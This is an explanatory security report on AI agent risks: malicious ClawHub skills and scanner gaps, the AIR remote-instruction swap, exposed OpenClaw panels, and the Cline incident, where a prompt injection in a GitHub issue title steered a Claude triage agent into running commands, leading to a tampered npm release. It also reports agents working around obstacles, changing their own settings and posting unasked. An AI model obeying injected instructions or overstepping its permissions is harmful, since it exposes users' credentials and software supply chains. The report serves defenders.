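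VirusTotal's four false alarms may also understate how often it wrongly flags harmless skills. The harmless skills in the test came from ClawHub and had already passed its screening, which includes VirusTotal, so skills that VirusTotal wrongly flags would have been less likely to be included.

### ClawHub's screening

ClawHub checks skills with VirusTotal and with its own scanner, which uses a language model, and shows users the results alongside each skill. The combination is sensible because VirusTotal recognizes known malware with few false alarms, while a language model can read instructions that contain no code.

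Nearly half of all skills carry a warning, which seriously limits how useful the warnings are. A user can't avoid every flagged skill without giving up much of ClawHub, and people soon learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. If ClawHub blocked every flagged skill, it would remove thousands of legitimate ones.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that hubs block only skills with critical findings until a person has reviewed them. This would have meant 534 reviews in early February, which a small team could manage. But Guo and colleagues put ClawHub's later size at over 64,000 skills. At the same rate of critical findings, about 8,600 of them would need human review, plus new releases every day.

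The screening also misses some malicious skills. Wang and colleagues found 230 that ClawHub was still offering despite both scanners. They don't say whether ClawHub had already put a warning on any of them, so it's unclear how many the scanners had classified as safe. Unit 42's five skills are clearer evidence of a failure, because neither scanner had blocked them.

Much of the work of catching malicious skills happens after they are published. Pandey and colleagues found no mention of a mandatory pre-publication review in ClawHub's documentation, although the hub runs automated checks on uploads. Removing a malicious skill can take a while. When Snyk published its audit, eight of the 76 confirmed malicious skills were still available on ClawHub.

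### The AIR experiment

A scanner can check only the files it receives, but a skill may tell the agent to fetch more instructions from a web page. Whoever controls that page can change those instructions after the scan without editing the skill.

In June 2026, the security company AIR tested skill screening with a skill called brand-landingpage. To attract users, AIR listed the skill on a widely used marketplace and paid for advertising on Instagram. According to the company, about 26,000 agents received the skill, including some on corporate accounts (The Hacker News, 2026). Every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe. These included scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). The skill itself contained no malicious code. It pointed agents to an outside address, and AIR replaced the content there after the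 skill had passed. The new instructions only collected the user's email address, but an attacker could have asked for much more.

The scanners correctly classified the files as harmless, but that result was of little use because the agent later acted on something the scanners had not scanned. Scanning the same files again would have given the same result.

The figure of 26,000 is AIR's own count of agents, not people. AIR also paid for advertising, so the total doesn't show how far such a skill would have spread through the marketplace alone. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's review through the public record on GitHub, points out that AIR sells security products, and marks which claims come only from the company. Even one agent is enough to show the central point, which is that the instructions could change after the review.

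### The gap between checking and use

Programmers have long known this problem in other software as "time of check to time of use". A program checks something that later changes, then uses the changed version as if the check still applied. With skills, months can pass between the check and the use.

Some skills deliberately let outside content change an agent's behavior for ordinary reasons. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a skill that told each agent to check regularly for new versions of the skill's instructions and install them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warned that Moltbook's operator could use this to take control of all 1.5 million users' agents. They had no evidence that the operator planned to, but someone who broke into the site could have done the same. In their audit, 2.9% of ClawHub's skills relied on outside content that could change how the agent behaved, compared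 with 21% of the confirmed malicious ones.

A skill's own files can also change, as they did in the Paperclip clones described in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Such changes are easier to make on hubs such as skills.sh, which list skills stored elsewhere, than on ClawHub, which keeps its own copies. The programs a skill depends on can change too, since nearly all skills with such dependencies leave at least one without a fixed version.

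A skill's publisher can also change after the skill is listed. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that hubs still linked to and that a stranger could have taken over. They affected 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. The original authors would have done nothing wrong, and the listings would have looked the same after a takeover.

ClawHub's fixed releases partly solve this problem, because a release's files stay the same after it passes a scan, but they don't help with web pages that the skill tells the agent to read. Checking a skill again just before use would help with changed files on any hub, provided the check is fast. Etteib and colleagues designed their detector to do this in under one second each time an agent loads a skill. But it would inspect only the skill itself, so instructions like AIR's would reach the agent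 after the check.

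## Why does automation repeat one configuration error across many systems?

The tools that set up and update computers copy wrong settings as accurately as right ones. Even with no attacker involved, a configuration error can therefore reach as many systems as a malicious skill, which reaches only the agents that install it.

An administrator who sets up 40 office computers by hand will probably make a mistake on one or two of them. Using a script usually leads to fewer mistakes, but any mistake in the script is repeated on all 40 computers. That is normally a good trade, except when the mistake is serious and nobody notices it in time.

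### How one setting reaches many systems

The simplest way for one error to reach many systems is through a shared default. Most people leave most settings alone, so a developer who picks a default configures every installation whose owner never looks at it. Defaults can also return after someone has changed them. Many people run OpenClaw in Docker, which packages a program into an isolated "container". According to OpenClaw's *Networking and storage*, the Docker set-up script writes a new settings file each time it runs and doesn't read the old one. If an operator had restricted network access in that file, rerunning the script would remove the restriction unless they loaded the old values first.

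People also copy settings from tutorials, colleagues and ready-made server images. A copied template works much like a default, except that its author can't update the copies, so correcting a mistake in a tutorial doesn't fix the systems of people who have already followed it. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* notes that the Gateway won't start with a login token that matches a placeholder from a published example. The developers presumably added this check because some people paste in an example and forget to change it.

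Systems with different owners and settings can still fail together if they share a component or a credential. For example, 40 email assistants that use the same mail connector will all stop working when it breaks. The token for an OpenClaw Gateway gives its holder full operator access, so if an administrator uses one token on 40 Gateways, anyone who steals it could take over all 40. Theft of a credential for publishing software can affect even more people, as in the Cline case, in which a tampered program was downloaded about 4,000 times.

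Automatic updates can spread a vendor's mistake to its customers before any of them has decided whether to install the update. They are also the fastest way to deliver a security fix, so turning them off is usually a bad idea.

Automation's speed makes these errors worse, because a script can delete the wrong files from 1,000 servers before anyone looks at the results. Somebody doing this by hand would have to log in 1,000 times, and would probably notice the problem after the first few servers.

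### Independent and shared errors

Suppose a company runs 1,000 systems, and each has a 1% chance of containing a particular error. The expected number of faulty systems is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, whether people configured the systems separately or one setting governs them all. The likely outcomes, however, are very different in the two cases.

If the errors are independent, the number of faulty systems has a standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically fall from the average) of

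√(np(1 − p)) = √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

where n is the number of systems and p is the chance of an error in each. The company will nearly always have between 4 and 16 faulty systems. If one setting governs everything, it will have either none or 1,000, and the standard deviation is n√(p(1 − p)), or about 100.

| 1,000 systems, 1% chance of error | Independent errors | One shared setting |
|---|---|---|
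| Expected number of faulty systems | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 100 |
| Chance that no system is faulty | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are faulty | Practically zero | 1% |

A company that can tolerate losing 20 systems will almost always withstand independent errors. If its systems share a setting, it will lose none of them 99% of the time and all of them the other 1%.

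A good record is weak evidence that a shared setting is safe. If a company makes 50 changes that each affect all its systems, and each change has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there's about a 60% chance that it will see no failures. Its staff could reasonably conclude that their process works, but the next change would still have a 1% chance of being wrong.

Most real groups of systems fall between the two extremes, with some settings in common and others chosen separately. If ρ is the correlation between errors on any two systems, the standard deviation becomes

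√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

When ρ is 0, this gives the figure for independent errors, and when ρ is 1, it gives the figure for a shared setting. At a correlation of only 0.1, the result is about 32, ten times the figure for independent errors. Even a fairly weak tendency for systems to fail together makes large failures much more likely.

A company can still have good reason to share one configuration across many systems, because engineers can check one setting far more carefully than 1,000. If that care cuts the chance of an error from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of faulty systems falls from ten to one. The remaining risk is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 systems are faulty at once.

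### Rate of spread and time to detection

The table assumes that a bad setting reaches every system. In practice, somebody may stop it on the way, so the number of affected systems is roughly

rate of spread × time to detection

If an update tool reaches 20 systems a minute and the staff notice an error after 30 minutes, the error will have reached about 600 systems. Halving either the rate or the delay would halve that number. The estimate is approximate because the rate may change and because the error keeps spreading until someone stops the tool. If an operator needs another ten minutes to work out how to stop it, the error will reach another 200 systems.

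The total also can't exceed the number of systems. If the same tool updated all 1,000 systems in one minute, an operator who noticed after five minutes would find as many faulty systems as one who noticed after 30. Faster detection would then shorten the failure but not reduce the number of systems affected.

How quickly people notice a configuration error depends mostly on what it does. If a setting crashes computers, users complain within minutes. An excessive permission, like the email assistant's permission to send, may have no visible effect for months. Even if such an error spreads slowly, it can reach many systems because nobody is trying to stop it.

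### Three failures without AI agents

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a clear case. Google kept some of its machines in other companies' buildings, where they handled user connections and stored copies of popular content. When it retired a rack of these machines, an automated process erased their disks. Once, the process failed after it had finished erasing the disks, and someone restarted it from the beginning to find out why.

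This time the program made a list of the disks that still needed erasing. The list was correctly empty, but the erasure system took an empty list to mean "everything". As a result, the program sent nearly all of Google's machines in those buildings to be erased, and their disks were blank within minutes.

Few users noticed, because the faulty command couldn't reach Google's own data centers, which had enough spare capacity to take over the traffic with only slightly slower responses. Reinstalling the machines took most of two days. By the definitions used here, the cause was a software bug rather than a configuration error, but the damage would have happened just as fast either way.

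CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows, and regularly sends it automatic updates, small files that describe new kinds of attack. On July 19, 2024, the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its own reviews of the incident.

The file used a type of rule with 21 input fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type had accepted anything in the last field, so the mismatch had caused no trouble. The new file was the first to check that field, so Falcon tried to read a value that wasn't there and crashed Windows. An error in CrowdStrike's automated checker had let the file pass.

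Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, an average of about 109,000 a minute over the 78 minutes. If the computers had crashed at a steady rate and CrowdStrike had stopped the update after ten minutes, the total would have been about 1.1 million. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon itself but not these files, so an office that had stayed one version behind still received the faulty file. Computers that were switched off until CrowdStrike withdrew the update were not affected.

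Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and, among other things, identifies automated traffic. According to the company's published account, its outage of November 18, 2025 began with a change that engineers made to a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change worked as intended, but it also gave an existing query access to a second set of entries for the same data, so the query began to return duplicates.

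Cloudflare used the results to build a file for its bot-detection software. It rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to every machine on its network. The duplicates doubled the file's size and pushed it past the software's fixed size limit. The software crashed, and visitors to many websites got error pages.

Finding the cause took much longer than spreading the file. The permission change had reached only part of the database, so some rebuilds produced a good file and others a bad one. The network recovered and failed again several times, which made engineers suspect an attack. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and restored an earlier one. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all systems were working by 17:06.

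### When one correction repairs everything

Cloudflare's recovery shows the advantage of a shared setting. The system that had sent a bad file to every machine could also send a good one, and most of the network was back within minutes. If the machines had contained thousands of unrelated errors, engineers would have had to diagnose each one.

This works only if the systems can still receive the correction. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but many computers were already crashing at every startup and couldn't stay on long enough to download the replacement. People had to repair many of them one at a time, often in person. A correct command also couldn't restore Google's erased disks, and correcting a permission can't recover data that someone has already stolen through it.

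Errors in a copied template are harder to correct, because the template can spread them widely without leaving any way to fix them centrally. Owners have to find out about the problem and fix their own copies, and many take a long time. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports measurements from Censys, a company that scans the public internet. Among exposed servers running Jenkins, a tool for building software, 5–9% moved to a newer version each month, and news of a vulnerability made little difference. If those rates stayed constant, half the servers would still be running their old version after about 7 to 14 months.

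Owners of servers running Cleo, a file-transfer product, upgraded even more slowly, at a median rate of 1.9% a month, until criminals began exploiting it. After the US government added two critical flaws to its list of actively exploited bugs and a ransomware gang claimed attacks, 63% of the servers that Censys still found had moved to a newer version by January 2025.

Some tools that connect agents to other services have a similar backlog. One is n8n, a workflow program that stores credentials for the services it connects. According to Pogorelec, 76.1% of exposed n8n servers that reported a version were running one with at least one critical vulnerability. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, cautions that such figures don't establish whether an attacker could break into a particular server. They are better evidence of how slowly fixes spread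 than of how many servers are open to attack.

### Counts of exposed OpenClaw installations

OpenClaw's Gateway has a control panel, a web page from which the owner runs the agent. The panel is exposed if anyone on the internet can load that page, even if they can't log in. Exposure is a configuration error if the owner meant to keep the panel private, and the owner may never notice it because the agent works as before.

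An exposed panel can let a stranger use everything the agent has access to. MITRE (2026), an American research organization, described a security researcher who had found hundreds of exposed panels by January 25. The researcher read credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file. The researcher also typed requests into the chat window to make the agent use its skills and to gain full administrator rights inside its container. MITRE doesn't say how many panels allowed this.

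The first large count came a few days later, when Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 exposed installations on January 31, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Most still required a token, so loading the page wasn't enough to control the agent. Censys searched for two page titles that used the program's older names, so it would have missed any panel that already used the name OpenClaw, which was a day old.

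In February, the security-rating company SecurityScorecard reported a larger count of 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Several installations can share an address, so counting installations rather than addresses raises the total by about 40%. On February 12, Constantinescu (2026) put the number at more than 135,000 in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* and called it a sharp jump from counts reported the same day.

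SecurityScorecard found the first 40,000 exposed OpenClaw installations within 24 hours of starting to scan. Much of the later increase was probably the scanner reaching installations that were already there. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* attributes the growth to adoption, which can explain only part of it. People were installing OpenClaw very quickly, but probably not quickly enough to triple the number of exposed installations in a few days.

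Scanning methods also affect the totals. A scanner may look for a page title, a response typical of the program, or the short text a server uses to identify itself. According to longform.social, searching for that text with Shodan, another scanning service, finds only a fraction of what Censys or SecurityScorecard reports. None of these methods can count every installation, because some owners use a tunnel, which carries their connection through another company's network, and their panels may not appear in any scan.

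The highest figure, almost 500,000 installations, is the least credible. Etay Maor of Cato Networks found that number in a live Censys search, up from 230,000 a week earlier, according to a VentureBeat interview from the RSAC 2026 security conference that Claw Times reposted. Pogorelec reports that Censys's own count for April 7 was 85,478 control panels. Maor's search probably matched many things besides control panels, or counted many panels more than once.

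Censys's counts are the most useful because comparing figures from one company avoids some of these problems. Censys found two panels on January 11, six days after the first release that included one. The count then rose from 21,639 at the end of January to 85,478 on April 7, a net increase of nearly 1,000 a day. In October, Sabin reported that Censys had found more than 54,000, the latest count available. Owners may have closed their panels, moved them behind tunnels or stopped using OpenClaw, and Censys may have changed its search, so the fall of about a third doesn't prove that people became more careful.

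SecurityScorecard's estimates of how many installations attackers could take over are less reliable than its counts. It flagged 12,812 installations as vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on the computer. That is about 45% of the addresses it had found, or 32% of the installations, but SecurityScorecard reported 63% in the same research and 35.4% in a later version. It also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but that doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

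### Did the default setting expose OpenClaw?

Published accounts disagree about the cause. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), reporting SecurityScorecard's findings, blamed OpenClaw's default settings, which it said leave the control panel accessible from the internet unless the owner restricts it. Constantinescu made the same claim. Censys wrote in January that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, which would mean that owners had exposed it themselves.

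Censys is right about the default for an ordinary installation. The December 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* gives it as "loopback", which accepts connections only from the same computer. Censys described this default on January 31, so the developers didn't introduce it in response to the February reports. A GitLab security advisory also describes local access as the default, as does a change to OpenClaw's documentation from March 2026 or earlier, *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat (#28001)*.

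The critics do have a point about the Docker set-up. OpenClaw's set-up script for Docker uses "lan" as its default, which lets the Gateway accept connections from outside the container. A Gateway that listened only locally would accept connections only from inside the container, so even its owner's browser couldn't reach it. An earlier change to the script, number 12504, already gives "lan" as the default.

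Docker then makes the container reachable from outside by "publishing" a port, normally on all the host computer's network connections. A home router usually blocks strangers, but on a rented server with a public address, the panel can end up on the internet even though the owner accepted every default. The server's firewall may not help, because traffic to a published port can bypass the rules that protect other programs. OpenClaw's documentation describes a separate set of rules for this traffic, but an owner who believed the firewall was already blocking the port would have had little reason to look for them.

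People who installed OpenClaw without Docker had to do something to expose it. They might have changed the network setting to reach the agent from a phone. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* also mentions port forwarding, which tells a router to let outside connections through, and mistakes in cloud firewall settings.

A reverse proxy is a program that passes visitors' requests on to the Gateway. If it runs on the same computer as the Gateway, it can make a stranger's request look local, even if the network setting hasn't changed. OpenClaw's current version does not treat such a request as local unless the owner has listed the proxy as trusted.

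The default alone didn't expose ordinary installations, but the Docker default could expose a server whose owner had changed nothing. Nobody has published how many of the exposed installations used Docker, so we can't say precisely how much of the exposure came from that default and how much from changes owners made.

SiliconANGLE reports that the exposed installations were concentrated at large cloud and hosting companies, which suggested to SecurityScorecard that people were reusing the same insecure set-ups. That is plausible, because cloud customers often start from a ready-made image or a tutorial. But rented servers usually have public addresses and home computers usually don't, so exposed installations would be concentrated at these companies even if every owner had made a separate mistake. Comparing the installations' configuration files would be a better test of whether people reused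 the same set-ups.

The Gateway's default network setting in Docker has also changed since the first reports. In the documentation from March or earlier, a Gateway in a container listened only locally by default. By December, the default was to accept connections from all networks. Upgrading could therefore open the Gateway to more networks for someone who started the container with their own commands rather than the set-up script. The Gateway won't start in that mode without a login, so the new default doesn't by itself give strangers control of the agent, but it lets more people reach the login page and any bug in the code behind it.

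## How did one misconfigured agent lead to about 4,000 downloads of a tampered program?

A configuration error in a software project can reach everyone who installs the project's program, whereas an exposed OpenClaw panel mainly endangers the person who runs it. In February 2026, such an error affected Cline, the company behind a popular coding agent of the same name. An intruder published a version of the agent that also installed OpenClaw, and npm recorded about 4,000 downloads of that version in eight hours. The intruder most likely got in through another AI agent, which Cline had set up to sort bug reports.

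### The agent that sorted bug reports

Cline develops its program in public on GitHub, where anyone with a free account can open an "issue", usually a bug report or a request. On December 21, 2025, the maintainers added an automated job, or workflow, that started a Claude agent whenever someone opened an issue. The agent read the issue, looked through the code and wrote a first reply.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), one setting let any GitHub user trigger the agent, and another let the agent run commands on the machine that ran the workflow. The workflow also copied each issue's title into the agent's instructions, so a stranger could put an order in a title and the agent might carry it out. Cline later called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning that any of them could run commands on the machine.

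Changing either setting would probably have stopped the attack here. By default, the software that connects Claude to GitHub runs only for people with permission to change the project. Keeping that default would have shut out strangers, who write most bug reports, and left the agent with little to do. Taking away the agent's ability to run commands would have limited its work much less, because it could still have read the reports and replied. The security researcher Adnan Khan recommended this restriction in *Clinejection* (2026), the article that disclosed and named the weakness.

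This step needed an AI agent, because an ordinary script that sorted issues by keyword would have treated an instruction in an issue's title as text to search. But outsiders had broken into build systems through bad workflow settings before anyone put agents in them. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) compares the case to a December 2024 attack on the Python project Ultralytics, in which attackers exploited a badly chosen workflow trigger, got code into the build and published malicious packages.

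A more resistant model might also have stopped the attack. Khan tested the weakness on a copy of Cline's project with Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, and the agent followed the injected instructions in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. The same model resisted most first attempts in benchmark tests, but that gives a project little protection if an attacker can find one text that works reliably against its set-up.

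Using a different model might have prevented the attack on Cline, but the maintainers couldn't have relied on that. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked three other Claude models in real GitHub workflows, and every injection through the text of an issue or a proposed change failed. But two of the three models followed instructions that arrived in a project file such as CLAUDE.md. The researchers also ran each attack five times, so by their calculation an attack that failed every time could still have a success rate of up to 43%.

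### From the bug reports to the releases

The workflow that ran the agent had few permissions on GitHub. It could read Cline's code and write in issues, but it couldn't change the code and didn't have the credentials for publishing Cline. The only valuable secret it could access directly was the key Cline used to pay for Claude.

The first workflow could affect releases through GitHub's cache, which stores files that one workflow has downloaded or built so that later ones can reuse them. All workflows on a project's main branch share this cache, even if nobody set them up to use it. Cline's second workflow published a test version every night, using some files from the cache. An intruder who controlled the first workflow could leave altered files for the nightly one, which, unlike the first, held the publishing credentials.

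Cline could have prevented this by having the nightly workflow fetch everything afresh instead of using the cache, which would have added a few minutes to each build. Its workflow for production releases already ran without the cache. The weakness had nothing to do with AI, since anyone who gets code to run in one workflow can try the same thing. Khan had published research on it before Cline added its agent.

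Anyone who held the tokens for publishing Cline's nightly test releases could also publish to its ordinary users. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, the two online stores that carry Cline's extension for code editors, tie a token to a publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline published its test and production extensions under the same identity. On npm, which carries the command-line version, a token can be limited to a single package, but Cline used one package for both kinds of release.

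Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval. But that approval was a step in Cline's own release pipeline, which anyone with the token could skip by publishing directly, again without involving an AI agent. A separate package and publisher identity for test versions would have limited the damage to people who had chosen to install those versions.

### Thirty-nine days without a fix

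Khan discovered the problem in late December and reported it privately on January 1, 2026, through GitHub and by email to Cline's security address. Khan wrote to one of Cline's developers on January 8, to the chief executive on January 18 and to the security address again on February 7. Khan received only a ticket number in reply. On February 9, Khan published the details, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

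Cline therefore had a working fix within half an hour of somebody there reading the report. If somebody had read it in the first three weeks of January, Cline would have removed the agent before the first known attempt to exploit it, on January 28. Cline needed a person to watch its security inbox, and no workflow setting could replace that.

Publishing the details was risky because it revealed the weakness to attackers at the same time as to Cline. In this case it seems to have done more good than harm, because someone had apparently found the weakness already and other attackers had only 30 minutes to use it.

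### The wrong token

Anyone who had already taken credentials through the hole could still use them after it was closed, so on February 9 Cline also replaced its publishing tokens. This worked for the two extension stores. On npm, the team deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens because the exposed one didn't appear there, and concluded that they had finished.

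The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on February 11 that it had revoked every earlier token, checked all its releases since December 21 and found nothing unauthorized. Six days later, Cline learned that the claim about npm could have been true. If Cline's account of the other stores is right, the claim about OpenVSX was either false or a day out of date.

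After replacing a credential, Cline now tests the credential itself instead of relying on the management page. This check takes little effort and would have stopped the attack even after the theft.

A setting on npm would have done so too. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, points out that Cline had already turned on trusted publishing, which lets npm accept releases straight from a project's GitHub pipeline without a long-lived token. But Cline hadn't turned off the older method, so a token still worked. Some accounts, including Snyk's, suggest that Cline adopted trusted publishing only after the incident. Cline says it now uses this method "exclusively", which fits Plate's reading of the package records.

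### Eight hours on npm

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) compared it with the previous, genuine version and found changes only in the file that describes the package. The intruder had raised the version number and added an instruction to install OpenClaw. npm carried out that instruction during installation, without users having to click or approve anything.

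The security company StepSecurity noticed the release 14 minutes after it appeared. A user account had published it by hand, and it lacked the usual record linking a release to its source code (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Cline put out a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the tampered one as deprecated, ending an exposure of just under eight hours.

Damage is roughly the rate of spread times the delay, and that rule fits this case well. Four thousand downloads in eight hours is about 500 an hour. If the rate was steady, only about 120 downloads happened before StepSecurity's alert, so nearly all of them came after an outside company had spotted the problem.

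Several accounts treated these downloads as compromised machines, as in the headline *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), but nobody has published a count of machines. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of Cline for the 30 days up to February 17, or about 4,600 in an average eight hours, so 4,000 is close to Cline's normal traffic. Like the install counts on skill hubs, the figure can include downloads by automated systems and miss copies that people pass on.

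Some real installations certainly took place. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

### How much harm did the release do?

Cline describes OpenClaw as a legitimate, non-malicious program and says that nobody accessed or stole user data. This is convincing for the release itself, because SafeDep's comparison showed nothing in the package that collected data, and many people install OpenClaw on purpose. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) makes a slightly weaker claim, that Cline reported no evidence of exposed user data.

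Likhith considers an OpenClaw installation dangerous because its Gateway runs in the background, survives restarts and can execute commands. Plate notes that the tampered package didn't start the Gateway. On most affected machines, OpenClaw would have been an unwanted program that nobody had switched on, and Plate thinks the incident was closer to a prank than a serious attack. Plate's description fits what the package did, because the danger Likhith describes applies only to machines where somebody later set OpenClaw up.

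Sources also label the incident differently. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, is headed "Malicious code in cline", although the program that the tampered version installed was harmless. The heading is still fair, because an intruder added that program without permission. Cline's official advisory rated the incident as low severity. Michael Bargury, a security researcher who investigated the break-in, strongly disputes that rating.

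A low rating fits the harm that users suffered, but it doesn't measure the danger they were in. The nightly workflow also held the tokens for the two extension stores, which were valid until February 9. If the intruder took them in late January, the intruder may have had about two weeks to publish a tampered version of Cline's extension, which had more than five million installs, many of which update automatically. Cline compared every release between December 21 and February 17 with its own records and found no other unauthorized version.

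### What is known about the intruder's route

Cline has confirmed the settings, the shared cache, its failure to revoke the token and the unauthorized release. It is less certain how the token left Cline's systems. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have stolen it through the bug-report agent, but doesn't say that the thief used this method. SafeDep wrote that nobody had publicly confirmed the method, while The Hacker News presented the whole chain as fact.

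The best evidence comes from Bargury (2026), who recovered deleted activity from a public archive of GitHub events in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Early on January 28 (UTC), an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation opened an issue on Cline's project with a prompt injection in the issue's title. About five minutes later the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error". More test issues followed over the next three days.

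Then, between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly workflow failed several times in an unusual way. Khan recognized the failures as typical traces of a tool Khan had written and published for testing shared caches. The failures are good evidence that someone had tampered with the stored files, but they don't prove that the intruder got the token out. Khan called the bug-report agent the "most obvious path".

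The dates make this path more likely. Cline closed it on February 9, so anyone who used it to take the token must have done so earlier, and the only known attempts fall in the right two weeks. The token could still have been stolen by another method. Bargury couldn't recover the files the account had used, which might have settled the question.

Bargury also plausibly explains how a stranger knew about the weakness before Khan's article. Khan had experimented on a public copy of Cline's project, where anyone could read the test issues from January 2 onward. The injection of January 28 closely resembled them. Khan has since stressed that none of the testing took place on Cline's own project. A private copy would have been safer, though the intruder could have worked out much of the method from research that was already public.

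Bargury is less convincing about who did it. The same account had attacked a test project of the software company New Relic a day earlier, using an older kind of injection that needed no AI. Because New Relic had invited researchers to look for such flaws and the program installed through Cline was harmless, Bargury concludes that the intruder was probably a bug hunter showing off a discovery. Bargury may well be right, but no public record connects the January account to the person who published the package three weeks later, or either of them to the anonymous email.

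### How common was the same set-up?

Cline had a public warning before it made the mistake. On December 4, 2025, 17 days before the agent went live, the security company Aikido published *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, 2025), a study of workflows that pass strangers' text to an AI agent with powerful tools. Daelman called the setting that lets anyone trigger Claude "extremely dangerous". In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger a workflow with that setting could almost always get it to leak a privileged GitHub token.

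Aikido found the general pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies and in Google's project for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Google fixed its workflow within four days of the report. Aikido had demonstrated the attack on a private copy with test credentials, without breaking into Google's project.

CyberScoop reported that Aikido had published simple commands that could override the default protection in Claude and in OpenAI's Codex. These commands are settings in the project's own workflow file, so outsiders can't change them unless they have permission to edit that file. The danger comes from maintainers who open the agent to everyone because they want it to answer all users.

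Aikido didn't say how many workflows it had examined, so its findings don't show how common the problem was. In May 2026, Wang, Hou and colleagues published *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They scanned 13,392 workflows that used AI and confirmed by hand that outsiders could exploit 496 of them, or 3.7%. In 103 of the 496, or 0.8% of all the workflows scanned, an outsider's text went straight to an agent with tools, as it did at Cline. In most of the others, a model wrote an answer and an ordinary script then acted on it.

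These are minimum figures. When the researchers checked 400 warnings that other scanners had raised and theirs had not, they found 13 more real cases.

Default settings seem to have made a large difference. The study found 5,212 workflows that used the same Claude software as Cline, but these included only 13 of the confirmed cases. GitHub's AI Inference, which has no built-in control over who may trigger it, appeared in 795 workflows and accounted for 393 confirmed cases. The two products do different jobs, so the default can't explain the whole gap. But few maintainers had added their own checks, and when an outsider's text was blocked, the control responsible usually came with the AI software.

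Major AI developers made the same mistake. OpenAI's public Codex project had an issue-sorting workflow that let anyone trigger the agent, and one of Google's official example workflows was also open to injection.

Cline's slow response wasn't unusual either. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 previously unknown cases in projects that seemed to be in use. They found no private way to report the problem for 102 of them. They had heard from maintainers in 26 cases by the time they published.

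An attacker who can exploit a workflow still needs several more steps to release a tampered program. Most of the confirmed cases would have let an outsider change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment. To repeat what happened to Cline, an attacker would also have needed a path from the workflow to credentials for publishing software. Nobody has counted how many of the 496 had such a path.

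## Do AI agents amplify configuration errors more than ordinary automation does?

An agent can do more damage than a script when a configuration error gives it too much access, because it may use that access in ways nobody planned. It may also notice the error and stop. Incidents and tests from 2026 include examples of both, but nobody has published a measurement of which effect is larger in ordinary use.

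### The case that agents make errors worse

Suppose an office gives a program permission to send email when it only needs to read it. If the program is a script that files invoices, the mistake may never matter, because no line of the script sends email. An agent with the same permission can send email whenever that seems to help with a task. Agents also tend to have broader permissions, since their owners can't predict which accounts a request will involve.

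A stranger could misuse the script only if it had a bug, but an agent accepts instructions in ordinary language, so they can exploit the mistake without knowing how to program. That is why the title of a bug report was enough to endanger Cline.

Agents also work around obstacles. A script that can't log in to a server usually stops with an error message, while an agent may look for another password and find one that a bad setting left readable. Some agents can also change their own settings, as Codex did when it followed the planted file in the Downloads folder.

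One agent's notes, code and messages often become part of another agent's context, so a mistake can reach systems that don't share the faulty setting. It can also spread through people. Stevie Bonifield of The Verge reported that an internal agent at Meta answered a technical question on a company forum without being told to post there. The advice was wrong, and as a result employees had unauthorized access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. The case suggests that agents can cause such errors, but it is weaker evidence that they cause worse ones, because a colleague could have posted the same bad advice.

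### The case that the problem is an old one

Excessive permissions, open network connections and exposed passwords caused trouble long before AI agents existed. Ordinary automation also spreads errors very quickly, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine what happens when an agent gets into the wrong system.

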